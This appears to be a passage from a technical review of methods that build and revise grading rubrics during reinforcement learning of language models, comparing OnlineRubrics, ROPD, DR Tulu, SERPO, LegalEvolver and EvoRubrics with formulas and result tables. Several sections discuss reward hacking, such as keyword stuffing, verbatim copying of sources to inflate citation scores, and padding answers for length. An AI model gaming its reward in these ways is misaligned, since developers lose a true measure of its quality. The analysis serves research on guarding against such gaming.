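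Suppose o3-mini adds a 3-point criterion, "states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide". One response's reward stays at 1, and the other's falls from 1 to 0.75. If these two responses were the whole group, their advantages would change from 0 for both to 1 and −1.

However, the remark is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The new criterion would teach the policy to make a false claim, and since the responses were otherwise tied, it would determine the whole update. The remark about solubility is arguably more useful, because if carbon dioxide keeps bubbling through, the water becomes acidic enough to dissolve the calcium carbonate, and the milkiness disappears. Comparing two responses makes their differences easy to find, but the model still has to identify which ones are improvements.

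### A bound on the error in the update

Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a theorem, Proposition 1. It assumes that the true quality of a response, $U$, is a weighted sum over a complete set of true criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let $f_E$ be the marks on the criteria in the rubric and $f_I$ the marks on the missing ones, with weights $w_E$ and $w_I$:

$$U = w_E^\top f_E + w_I^\top f_I, \qquad R = w_E^\top f_E$$

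Training changes the policy's parameters along a gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Let $g_U$ be the gradient for true quality and $g_R$ the gradient for the rubric's reward. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid x)\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how strongly the probability of a response $o$ to a prompt $x$ depends on the parameters $\theta$. It depends only on the policy and the prompts. The other factor, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. If these total 10, adding a missing criterion with a weight of 4 lowers the bound by 40%.

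The difference between the gradients is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ multiplied by the missing part of the reward, $U-R$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes, and the missing part can't be larger than $\|w_I\|_1$. The published proof writes "=" in two steps where only "≤" holds, but the result is correct. The bound could be halved, because the missing part varies over a range of width $\|w_I\|_1$, so its standard deviation is at most half that width.

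The theorem helps OnlineRubrics only if the added criteria belong to the true set. A spurious criterion with weight $v$ rewards something that isn't part of true quality, so it increases the last factor to $\|w_I\|_1+|v|$. If a set of additions contains genuine criteria with a total weight of $G$ and spurious ones with a total weight of $S$, the factor becomes

$$\|w_I\|_1 - G + S$$

The bound therefore improves only if more than half of the added weight is genuine. With a missing weight of 10, adding 6 genuine and 2 spurious points lowers the factor to 6, while adding 3 genuine and 5 spurious points raises it to 12. This assumes that the genuine criteria get the right weights. Giving a genuine criterion more than twice its proper weight makes the bound worse than leaving it out.

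We can't assume that a model will propose only valid criteria. In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that even leading models were much worse than people at specifying them. Those models may have been at a disadvantage because they had no pairs of responses to compare, but OnlineRubrics has no check that would remove invalid criteria. In Rubrics on Trial, Yang and colleagues test each criterion on specially written responses before accepting it. They list the extra work this takes as a limitation, even though they do it only once per prompt, before training.

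Adding even a genuine criterion can make an update worse. Suppose the rubric lacks two criteria worth 3 points each, one for detail and one for brevity, and every response meets exactly one of them. Together they would add 3 points to every response, so leaving both out causes no error. Adding only the detail criterion halves the bound on the error but increases the error itself, because the update now pushes the policy towards detail with no reward for brevity to offset it.

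The theorem also deals with plain rewards, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A missing criterion that would break a tie therefore matters as much with a weight of 0.01 as with a weight of 3, so a small missing weight doesn't guarantee a small error in GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues reasonably call the theorem a "formal motivation". It gives a reason to look for missing criteria, but evidence that OnlineRubrics finds useful ones has to come from experiments.

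### Results against fixed rubrics

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two datasets, making three passes through each. One has 1,500 everyday prompts, with an average of 10.4 human-written criteria per prompt. The other has 1,864 expert problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with an average of 18.0 criteria per problem.

The experiments compared OnlineRubrics with five other rewards. In the simplest, o3-mini rated each response without a rubric. The second used rubrics that o3-mini had written in advance, and the third used rubrics that people had written in advance. The last two added criteria to the human rubrics. One added the universal requirements from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, and the other added "pointwise" criteria that o3-mini wrote after seeing a single response from the starting model.

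The table shows the results for everyday prompts. The rubric score is the percentage of available points on 487 held-out prompts. A win means that Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the response over the starting model's in both presentation orders.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Wins | AlpacaEval | Length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
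| Rating without a rubric | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human, with universal requirements | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human, with pointwise criteria | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
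| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

For the policies trained on expert problems, the outside tests were GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Wins | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.6 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| Rating without a rubric | 36.7 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 79.1 |
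| Model-written rubrics | 37.1 | 46.4 | 36.6 | 79.2 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 51.8 | 36.2 | 79.9 |
| Human, with universal requirements | 39.7 | 53.3 | 36.6 | 80.1 |
| Human, with pointwise criteria | 40.9 | 57.1 | 33.6 | 78.3 |
| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 41.4 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 80.0 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 41.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 | 80.5 |

In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over human rubrics alone. This matches the AlpacaEval result, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 54.0% or 55.0%, depending on the control. AlpacaEval shares no criteria with the training data, so the full reported gain appears on an outside evaluation.

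The gain shrinks a lot when AlpacaEval adjusts for length, to 3.5 points with the starting model as the control and 2.4 with the previous step as the control. The adjustment reduces the best policy's win-rate gain over the starting model even more, from 25.0 points to 2.2. Longer answers therefore seem to account for most of the improvement on this benchmark.

Gains over human rubrics on the other outside tests were 3.3 to 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, 1.4 to 1.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.1 to 0.6 on GSM8K. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a gain of 1.9 points is about four questions. The Arena-Hard gain is the most convincing, though it isn't adjusted for response length.

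On held-out prompts, OnlineRubrics raised the rubric score by about 2 points in both datasets. The rubrics used for this score contain only human-written criteria, so the policy got no direct credit for meeting the criteria o3-mini added. But GPT-4.1-mini was the judge in both training and this test, so some of the gain could reflect its grading tendencies. Gemini's preferences, which didn't depend on a rubric, also favoured OnlineRubrics. Its wins increased over human rubrics by 5.4 to 6.0 points on everyday prompts and by 4.7 to 9.2 points on expert problems.

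### Pairs, control policies and timing

Training with the pointwise criteria did almost as well as OnlineRubrics on held-out rubric scores, but worse on every outside benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, the trained policy scored below the starting model. This is probably because a single response provides no evidence about what makes one answer better than another, so o3-mini produces more spurious criteria. The held-out rubric score did not reveal the decline, so relying on it alone can be misleading.

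The comparison doesn't prove that using pairs made the difference. The pointwise version used only responses from the starting model, so it lacked both a second response and any response from the current policy. A fairer test would have given o3-mini single responses from the current policy.

The choice of control made little difference. Using the previous step as the control was better on seven of the nine measures, mostly by less than a point. This is surprising if the aim is to detect how training has changed the policy, because policies one step apart are nearly identical. The useful differences seem to be those between any two samples. Comparison with the starting model can reveal a bad habit that all the current rollouts share, but this extra information may often go unused, because a criterion against that habit would give every rollout the same score and cancel out in GRPO.

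Rezaei and colleagues didn't test whether the comparisons need to happen during training. They could have compared the starting model's responses once and kept the resulting criteria fixed. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that revises rubrics with the help of a memory, offers some evidence. With a separate rubric for each prompt, revising during training beat the initial rubrics by 1.7 to 2.3 points on four benchmarks, but it beat a fixed copy of its own final rubrics by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on five benchmarks. Most of the gain came from better criteria, and little from when they changed. However, a developer still needs some way to find those criteria, and AMARIS found them by revising during training.

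### What the new criteria ask for

To find out what OnlineRubrics had added, Rezaei and colleagues had a model compare the initial rubrics with those from the last pass through the data and sort the changes into themes. The most common theme was transparent, reproducible reasoning. Practicality made up 8.3% of the samples and resistance to gaming 7.7%. Smaller themes included planning over time, clear organization, causal explanation and handling uncertainty.

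Some of these themes follow from the instructions. Because o3-mini was told to look for reward hacking, the number of criteria against gaming is weak evidence of how often the policy did it. Many criteria are also vague. One requires that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which two judges could easily mark differently. Rezaei and colleagues' own instructions for writing rubrics in advance give "Response is too verbose" as an example of a bad criterion and suggest a word limit instead.

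One expert prompt asks for an economical way to make a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a common laboratory chemical, and for the hazards involved. The human rubric has 20 criteria, with positive weights totaling 51. With the starting model as the control, OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43 points, so o3-mini supplied nearly half of the available points. Thirty of the added points are for additional material such as reaction yields, monitoring, purification, scaling up and cost analysis, and only 3 are for being concise. If other rubrics changed in the same way, that would help explain the longer answers.

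Some additions also repeat criteria in the human rubric. For example, the human rubric already gave 5 points for starting from glyoxal, and a new criterion gives 4 more for almost the same thing. The merging step compares the new criteria only with one another, so it can't detect this overlap.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

In OnlineRubrics, both responses in a pair come from versions of the same small model, so o3-mini has to determine which features are better. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's responses with answers from a much stronger model. Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the abilities of a larger teacher, and it is "on-policy" when the student gets feedback on its own responses. On-policy distillation usually requires the teacher's probability for each word, which many companies don't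 release. The paper's method, ROPD, needs only the teacher's text.

For each prompt, ROPD has the teacher write four answers and the student write eight. The teacher reads all twelve and writes a rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, focusing on qualities that its own answers consistently have and the student's tend to lack. The criteria must allow for other valid methods, and a judge must be able to apply them without seeing the teacher's answers. The same teacher model then grades the student's responses without being told their source, and GRPO uses the weighted total as the reward. ROPD has no permanent human-written rubric, so it writes a complete new one at each step.

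Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The table shows accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that each policy attempted 16 times.

| Training reward | AIME24 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.17% |
| Teacher's rating, no rubric | 62.50% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 60.79% |
| Rubric from the teacher's answers | 61.39% |
| Rubric from the student's responses | 62.25% |
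| ROPD, with both | 65.02% |
| ROPD with one teacher answer | 47.08% |
| ROPD with a separate rubric for each response | 61.25% |
| ROPD with a judge that sees each response's source | 61.75% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on any reasonable feedback from a strong model. Rubrics based on only the teacher's answers or only the student's responses did slightly worse than a plain rating. ROPD, which uses both, scored 2.52 points higher than the rating, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. ROPD also came first on the six other benchmarks, which makes its lead more credible, though on those outside mathematics it beat the next-best method by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

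Changing the number of teacher answers had the largest effect in the table. With only one, accuracy fell by 17.9 points, to far below the result with no teacher answers. Hong and colleagues explain that criteria based on a single answer reflect that answer's approach and penalize other valid solutions. The teacher also gets about a fifth of AIME24 problems wrong, so a single answer can be misleading, while disagreement among four answers can reveal a mistake.

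Hong and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of rollouts exploited the rubric with tricks such as keyword stuffing. They say each rubric limits what such tricks can earn by giving heavy weight to a correct final answer. Their published instructions and example don't fully support this. The instructions require a check that the response gives an answer in the right form, and in the example, a made-up solution earns 5 of 22 points for "an explicit final answer" that is wrong. The exploitation rate could be higher on open-ended tasks, where errors are harder to detect, but they leave those tasks to future work.

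### Why all rollouts for a prompt share one rubric

OnlineRubrics pools the criteria from all eight pairs and grades every rollout on the whole pool, so the rubric is the same for all of them. If a comparison reveals a fault in one rollout, every other rollout with the same fault loses the points too.

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so every rollout in the group must be graded with the same rubric. Suppose two rollouts give the same limewater answer, without the claim about carbon dioxide. If the judge grades one with the original 9-point criterion and the other with the 3-point criterion added, their rewards are 1 and 0.75. GRPO would then make the same text more likely in one case and less likely in the other. If the answers differed, the worse one could get a higher reward because its rubric was easier. When all rollouts share a rubric, its difficulty affects them equally and doesn't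 distort the comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise requires both responses to be graded with the same rubric when turning rubric scores into preferences.

ROPD scored 3.77 points lower with separate rubrics than with a shared one, which fits this argument. But the teacher wrote each separate rubric after seeing only one of the student's responses, so it also had less chance to notice weaknesses the responses had in common. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two effects. A further experiment could isolate the effect of sharing by grading each response with a rubric drawn at random from the separate ones, and comparing that with grading the whole group on one of them.

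Rubrics can differ between prompts and between training steps because GRPO never compares rewards across prompts or steps. But changing the criteria makes checkpoints harder to compare, and Chen and colleagues suggest keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety fixed while changing the detailed ones. OnlineRubrics goes further and keeps every human-written criterion, so a developer can still track the score on those alone.

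## Maintaining a changing pool of criteria during training

OnlineRubrics discards its new criteria after each use, so o3-mini must find the same fault again when the prompt recurs. The alternative is to keep new criteria in a pool and decide which ones stay. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) did this for deep research, where a model answers an open question by searching for sources and writing a long report with citations.

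The policy can think, call a search tool, write its answer or cite a source. Its tools search the web and scientific papers, and read web pages. Each citation links a claim to a specific passage, so a reader can check the claim.

Rubrics for such reports are hard to write from memory because the generator may not know the relevant findings. Before training, Shao and colleagues therefore ran a web search for each question and had GPT-4.1 use the results to write the starting criteria. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset and kept their existing rubrics.

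### Adding and pruning at every step

Each time a question comes up, the policy writes a group of reports. GPT-4.1 receives these reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, and writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria describe a strength or a relevant finding that the rubric doesn't cover yet. Negative criteria describe common faults, including reward hacking. For example, a negative criterion can penalize copying source text word for word, which can make a policy's citations look more accurate.

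The generator, GPT-4.1, has more information than the policy because each rollout contains only its own searches, while GPT-4.1 receives the search results from every rollout in the group. If one rollout contains an important study, GPT-4.1 can turn it into a criterion for the whole group.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted sum of these scores is the main part of the reward. Separate rewards cover format, searching and citations. The method then removes any added criterion on which all reports scored the same and, from the others, keeps a fixed number whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

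This rule favours criteria that divide the group evenly. With eight rollouts and yes-or-no marks, a criterion that four reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single report meets has 0.33. A criterion that rewards a finding made in only one rollout can therefore be dropped in favour of a more ordinary one. The rule also removes penalties that have worked. Once no report copies its sources, the criterion against copying has a standard deviation of zero and leaves the pool, and GPT-4.1 has to identify the habit again if it returns.

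### What the changing pool added

Shao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 16,000 research sessions by GPT-5, then applied reinforcement learning to produce DR Tulu-8B. The table compares it with other systems available at the time. ScholarQA-CS2 covers scientific literature and includes grading of citations, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
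|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

(The paper prints 53.9 as the average in the second row, but the four scores average 54.5.)

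DR Tulu-8B beat Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open model, by 15.6 points. Much of that lead comes from ScholarQA-CS2, where the earlier open models got no credit for citations because they didn't write any. On the other three benchmarks, the lead averages 6.8 points, and DR Tulu-8B is 2.0 points behind OpenAI Deep Research. Running DR Tulu-8B costs about $0.0018 per ScholarQA-CS2 question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research.

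These results don't show how much the changing criteria contributed. To compare kinds of fixed rubric, Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps on scientific questions only.

| Fixed rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
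| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

All three rubrics raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score, but only one of the other nine scores improved. Searching before writing the criteria added about a point on average. It did not help on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark closest to the training questions, so it helped mainly by limiting losses on the other benchmarks.

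In a longer comparison of up to 2,500 steps, models trained with only the starting criteria scored up to 2 points lower, averaged over three benchmarks, than models trained with the changing pool. The gap widened during training, which is consistent with fixed criteria becoming less useful. Reinforcement learning added 11 points overall, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on changing the criteria. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain from the changing pool came from better criteria or better timing, though timing mattered little in *AMARIS*.

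The method doesn't seem to need a strong generator. After 1,000 steps, a version with Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the version with the GPT models.

Shao and colleagues have released the model, training data, rubrics, code, evaluation suite and their library of search tools. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026.

### A rerun on social questions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tried DR Tulu's evolving rubrics on very different tasks. Their models judged a speaker's sentiment (MOSEI), detected punchlines (UR-FUNNY), explained people's intentions (IntentQA) and followed preferences a user had stated earlier (PrefEval). They trained Qwen3.5-9B without using the correct answers. The table shows averages over three training runs.

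| Training reward | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | IntentQA | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.9 | 63.1 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| Fixed rubrics | 65.0 | 64.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Evolving rubrics | 65.2 | 64.5 | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| RLCE | 70.9 | 69.5 | 58.5 | 75.4 |

Evolving rubrics did no better than fixed ones, scoring less than a point higher or lower. RLCE, Ong and colleagues' method, did better on all four tasks, though its lead over the best competing method on IntentQA was within the variation between runs. For each pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the starting model writes tests of what the clip or conversation should contain if one answer is right and the other wrong. It then checks the tests, and the best-supported answer earns the reward.

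Ong and colleagues also measured what share of the variation in reward on MOSEI came from the difference between correct and incorrect answers. It was 65–85% for RLCE and about 30–36% for both kinds of rubric. Most of the spread in the rubric rewards was therefore between answers that were equally right or equally wrong. The measure favours RLCE, because RLCE gives identical answers the same reward apart from a small format bonus, whereas a rubric may also grade the explanation. Even so, the result shows why spread alone is a poor test of a criterion.

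The rerun is weaker evidence about research reports, because sentiment and humour questions have short answers that depend on the clip itself, so a search can add little. Ong and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method.

### Two criteria that cancel

Spread also doesn't depend on the sign of a criterion. If a generator copies an active criterion but turns its reward into a penalty, the copy has the same standard deviation as the original, so a rule based only on spread can keep both.

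Suppose the pool has room for two criteria, each worth 1 point, and the starting criteria give four reports equal scores. Two of the candidate criteria have the same wording, "quotes its sources directly", but one rewards this and the other penalizes it.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes its sources directly (+1) | met | met | – | – | 0.50 |
| Quotes its sources directly (−1) | met | met | – | – | 0.50 |
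| Compares at least two studies (+1) | met | – | – | – | 0.43 |

With all three criteria, the quotation points cancel and Report A gets the highest reward, with an advantage of 1.73. Pruning by spread keeps the first two criteria, which have the most spread, and drops the third. The points from the remaining two cancel for every report, so each report gets a net score of 0 from the pool, all the advantages are 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

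The tie also makes the update vulnerable to judge errors. If the judge makes a mistake only when marking the penalty, and decides that Report C quotes its sources when it doesn't, that mistake determines the whole update.

Two criteria with opposite wording and opposite signs count the same behaviour twice. For example, "compares at least two studies" (+1) and "fails to compare studies" (−1) both reward comparison. Merging similar criteria would fix this pair, but for the quotation pair, the merging step must also detect the contradiction and choose which criterion to keep. Some opposing criteria, such as one for detail and one for brevity, are legitimate and should stay.

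### How SERPO guards its pool

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a criterion only if its scores vary across responses and tend to favour better ones. It trains a model on the prompts the model will have to answer, without labels or outside help. Frozen copies of the starting model write the criteria and judge the responses.

For each prompt, SERPO stores examples of good, normal and bad responses. Every time the prompt comes up, it ranks eight rollouts with the current rubric and picks three whose scores are well separated. It keeps the examples from the last three visits, nine in all, and uses them to calculate each criterion's utility:

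$$d_m = 4\,\text{Var}(z_m)\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{C_m-D_m}{C_m+D_m+T_m}\right)$$

Here $z_m$ is the judge's estimated probability that a response meets criterion $m$, or 1 minus that probability if the criterion describes a fault. Among pairs of responses from different groups, $C_m$ is the number in which the better response scores higher on the criterion, $D_m$ is the number in which it scores lower, and $T_m$ is the number that are nearly tied. The factor of 4 scales the variance to a maximum of 1.

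Suppose the good responses all score 0.9 on a criterion, the normal ones 0.5 and the bad ones 0.1. The variance term is 0.43 and all 27 pairs are in the right order, so the utility is 0.43. A copy with the sign reversed has the same variance, but all 27 pairs are in the wrong order, so its utility is 0. SERPO also uses the utilities as weights, with a minimum of 0.01, so the reversed copy gets a weight of only 0.01 and can't cancel the original even if both are in the pool.

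SERPO separates proposing criteria from accepting them. On every third visit, the generator compares the stored responses and proposes up to five criteria, and SERPO calculates the utility of each from the judge's scores. The pool holds at most 15 criteria. When it is full, a new criterion needs a utility above 0.05 and more than 0.02 higher than that of the weakest existing criterion. SERPO also rejects new criteria that almost all stored responses meet or almost all miss, and those whose scores follow response length too closely.

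To find duplicates, a model compares two criteria twice, once in each order, because the order can influence its answer. SERPO merges them only if the model calls them duplicates both times, they have the same sign, and their marks agree on at least 90% of the responses they share. Because the signs must match, SERPO would never merge "compares studies" as a reward with "fails to compare studies" as a penalty, even though they test the same thing and would both have high utility.

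SERPO deletes a criterion only after it has ranked in the lowest-utility quarter of the pool three times in a row. DR Tulu can remove a criterion after a single group of rollouts.

The main weakness is that SERPO uses the rubric to decide which responses are good. If the starting criteria favour padded answers, those answers go into the good group, and new criteria that favour padding look useful. The limit on length correlation helps with this bias but not with others. SERPO's rules therefore keep the pool consistent but don't ensure that its criteria are correct. SERPO also calculates the utility of new criteria on the same stored responses that the generator used to propose them, so the test is not fully independent.

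On HealthBench, SERPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 32.3 to 49.8, compared with 43.5 when the rubric stayed fixed. Across three benchmarks, responses grew to 1.38 times their original length with SERPO and 2.29 times with the fixed rubric. Both results come from new answers to the prompts used in training. On LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark outside the training set, the fixed rubric scored slightly higher, with 63.6 compared with SERPO's 62.5. The main experiments don't switch off the duplicate check, the admission threshold or the removal rule separately, so it is unclear which of them matter.

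### Freezing the rubric for a whole round

SERPO can change a prompt's rubric every time the prompt comes up, while *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) revises its rubrics only between rounds of training. LegalEvolver's policy predicts the outcome of criminal cases, including the charge, the applicable law and the prison term. To do this, it searches statutes, precedents and other legal sources, and the rubrics are used to grade its search queries.

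In one case, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A better query than "elements of the crime of fraud" includes that fact and asks about both crimes. LegalEvolver finds such differences by comparing attempts at the same case that led to more and less accurate predictions.

LegalEvolver keeps the criteria and their weights fixed during each round while GRPO trains the policy, which Yang and colleagues say gives the policy a consistent standard. The updated policy then attempts the training cases again, and a strong model proposes new criteria from the results. LegalEvolver merges these with the old criteria and tests the combined set on held-out pairs of attempts. Old criteria have to pass again, so LegalEvolver can drop those that no longer favour the better attempt.

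This test has a firmer basis than SERPO's because the actual court judgment determines which attempt was better. But a prediction can be right despite a poor search, so some pairs will be misleading. The test pairs also come from attempts collected before the first round, so they might not contain the mistake a new criterion describes, since it may be one that only the improved policy makes.

Over three rounds with equal numbers of training steps, gains with a fixed rubric shrank while LegalEvolver kept improving. Its final average was 61.5%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary GRPO without query rubrics. The reward also includes the accuracy of the final prediction, which limits the effect of a bad query criterion.

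### A current rubric or a stable target

The methods differ in how often they revise the criteria and in what they check first.

| Method | When new criteria arrive | What decides whether they stay |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | every visit to a prompt | nothing, since they last for one update |
| DR Tulu | every visit to a prompt | the spread of their scores |
| SERPO | every third visit | spread and agreement with the current ranking |
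| LegalEvolver | after each round of training | tests on separate pairs with known outcomes |

SERPO's schedule is fairly slow. With 500 HealthBench prompts and 48 per step, a pass through the data takes about 10 steps, so each prompt gets new criteria roughly every 31 steps, or about ten times in the full run.

Frequent revision keeps the criteria relevant to what the policy currently does, which matters more when its answers change a lot. When Ong and colleagues stopped RLCE from writing new tests during training, its score fell from 71.7 to 69.4 on MOSEI, where the policy picks from a fixed list of labels. On PrefEval, where answers are free text, it fell from 77.8 to 46.6, probably because many of the old tests were about answers the policy no longer gave. Each result comes from one training run.

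A stable rubric also gives the policy time to learn a requirement before it disappears, and lets a developer compare scores within a round. With constant revision, training can alternate between conflicting requirements. A pool might reward detail until every report is detailed, replace that criterion with one for brevity, and then need the detail criterion again. DR Tulu limits this risk by keeping its starting criteria throughout.

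The schedule also changes how much harm a bad criterion can do. In OnlineRubrics, it affects one update for one prompt, while in LegalEvolver it can affect every matching search for a whole round. Freezing a rubric therefore makes careful testing more important, but also more practical, because the developer only has to do it once per round. The experiments mostly compare some revision with none, so they support revising the criteria but don't show how often to do it.

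## Training the rubric writer alongside the model

DR Tulu and SERPO keep revising the rubric, but the model that writes the criteria doesn't get better at it. A developer can train the rubric generator too, but it then needs its own reward, so the developer has to score the quality of its rubrics. In *EvoRubrics* (June 2026), researchers at Peking University do this at every training step.

### Two updates in every step

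In *EvoRubrics*, the policy and the generator share one base model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. Each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays fixed.

For each medical question, the policy writes four responses and the generator writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. The generator sees only the question, so it can adapt to the policy only through what it learned in earlier steps. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades every response with every rubric. If $S_{ij}$ is the score of response $i$ under rubric $j$, the two rewards are

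$$r_i^{\text{policy}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j} S_{ij}, \qquad r_j^{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{4}\,(d_j + v_j + a_j + c_j)$$

Discrimination, $d_j$, is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores for the four responses. Diversity, $v_j$, is the average distance between the embeddings of the rubric's criteria. Alignment, $a_j$, is the judge's rating of how closely the rubric resembles the one that physicians wrote for the question. Constructiveness, $c_j$, is how much the judge's scores under the physicians' rubric rise after the policy revises its responses using the generated rubric. GRPO then updates the policy by comparing the four responses, and the generator by comparing the four rubrics.

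Only alignment and constructiveness discourage criteria that separate responses by irrelevant features. A rubric about layout can have high discrimination and varied criteria, but it won't resemble the physicians' rubric, and following it won't raise a response's score under the physicians' rubric.

### One group through both updates

Suppose the policy writes the four limewater responses from the earlier example, and the generator writes three rubrics (one fewer than in the real method). One is the original chemistry rubric. Another is so easy that every response gets full marks. The third rewards bullet points, which only B and C use.

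| Response | Chemistry | Easy | Layout | Policy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.29 |

The layout rubric has the widest spread of scores, so it dominates the average. The policy learns to write more like B, which contains the false claim about the splint, and less like A, which has the best chemistry.

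The next table shows the generator's update, with made-up but plausible values for the last three measures. The final column leaves out alignment and constructiveness.

| Rubric | Discrimination | Diversity | Alignment | Constructiveness | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.381 | 1.40 | −0.40 |
| Easy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.250 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
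| Layout | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.88 | 1.37 |

The generator learns to write more rubrics like the chemistry one when all four measures are used, but it would learn to write rubrics about layout without the physicians' rubric. This correction does not affect the current step, because the policy's reward counts every rubric equally, however low that rubric's own reward is.

The safeguard also works on whole rubrics, so one bad criterion among ten may barely lower the reward. A training rubric shown in *EvoRubrics*, for a question about warning signs of severe throat swelling, deducts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor (noisy breathing from a narrowed airway) and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Both belong in a good answer, and other criteria in the same rubric reward nearly the same content. The diversity measure can't detect this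 kind of error because it ignores the points, and the judge could easily miss the error when comparing two long lists.

### Comparisons and ablations

The researchers first trained the models to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, then compared reinforcement learning methods starting from those models. One baseline used the physicians' rubrics directly, another was OnlineRubrics, and a third was RuscaRL, which puts some of the criteria in the policy's prompt as hints. FollowBench tests compliance with several constraints at once, and MT-Bench rates chat responses from 1 to 10.

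| Training | HealthBench-Hard, 8B | HealthBench-Hard, 4B | Gunjal's medical questions, 4B | MT-Bench, 4B | FollowBench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.9% | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Imitation only | 34.3% | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 38.3% | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 37.7% | 8.0% | 38.7% | 6.40 | 23.7% |
| RuscaRL | 14.2% | 18.9% | 40.9% | 7.64 | 31.9% |
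| EvoRubrics | 42.3% | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |

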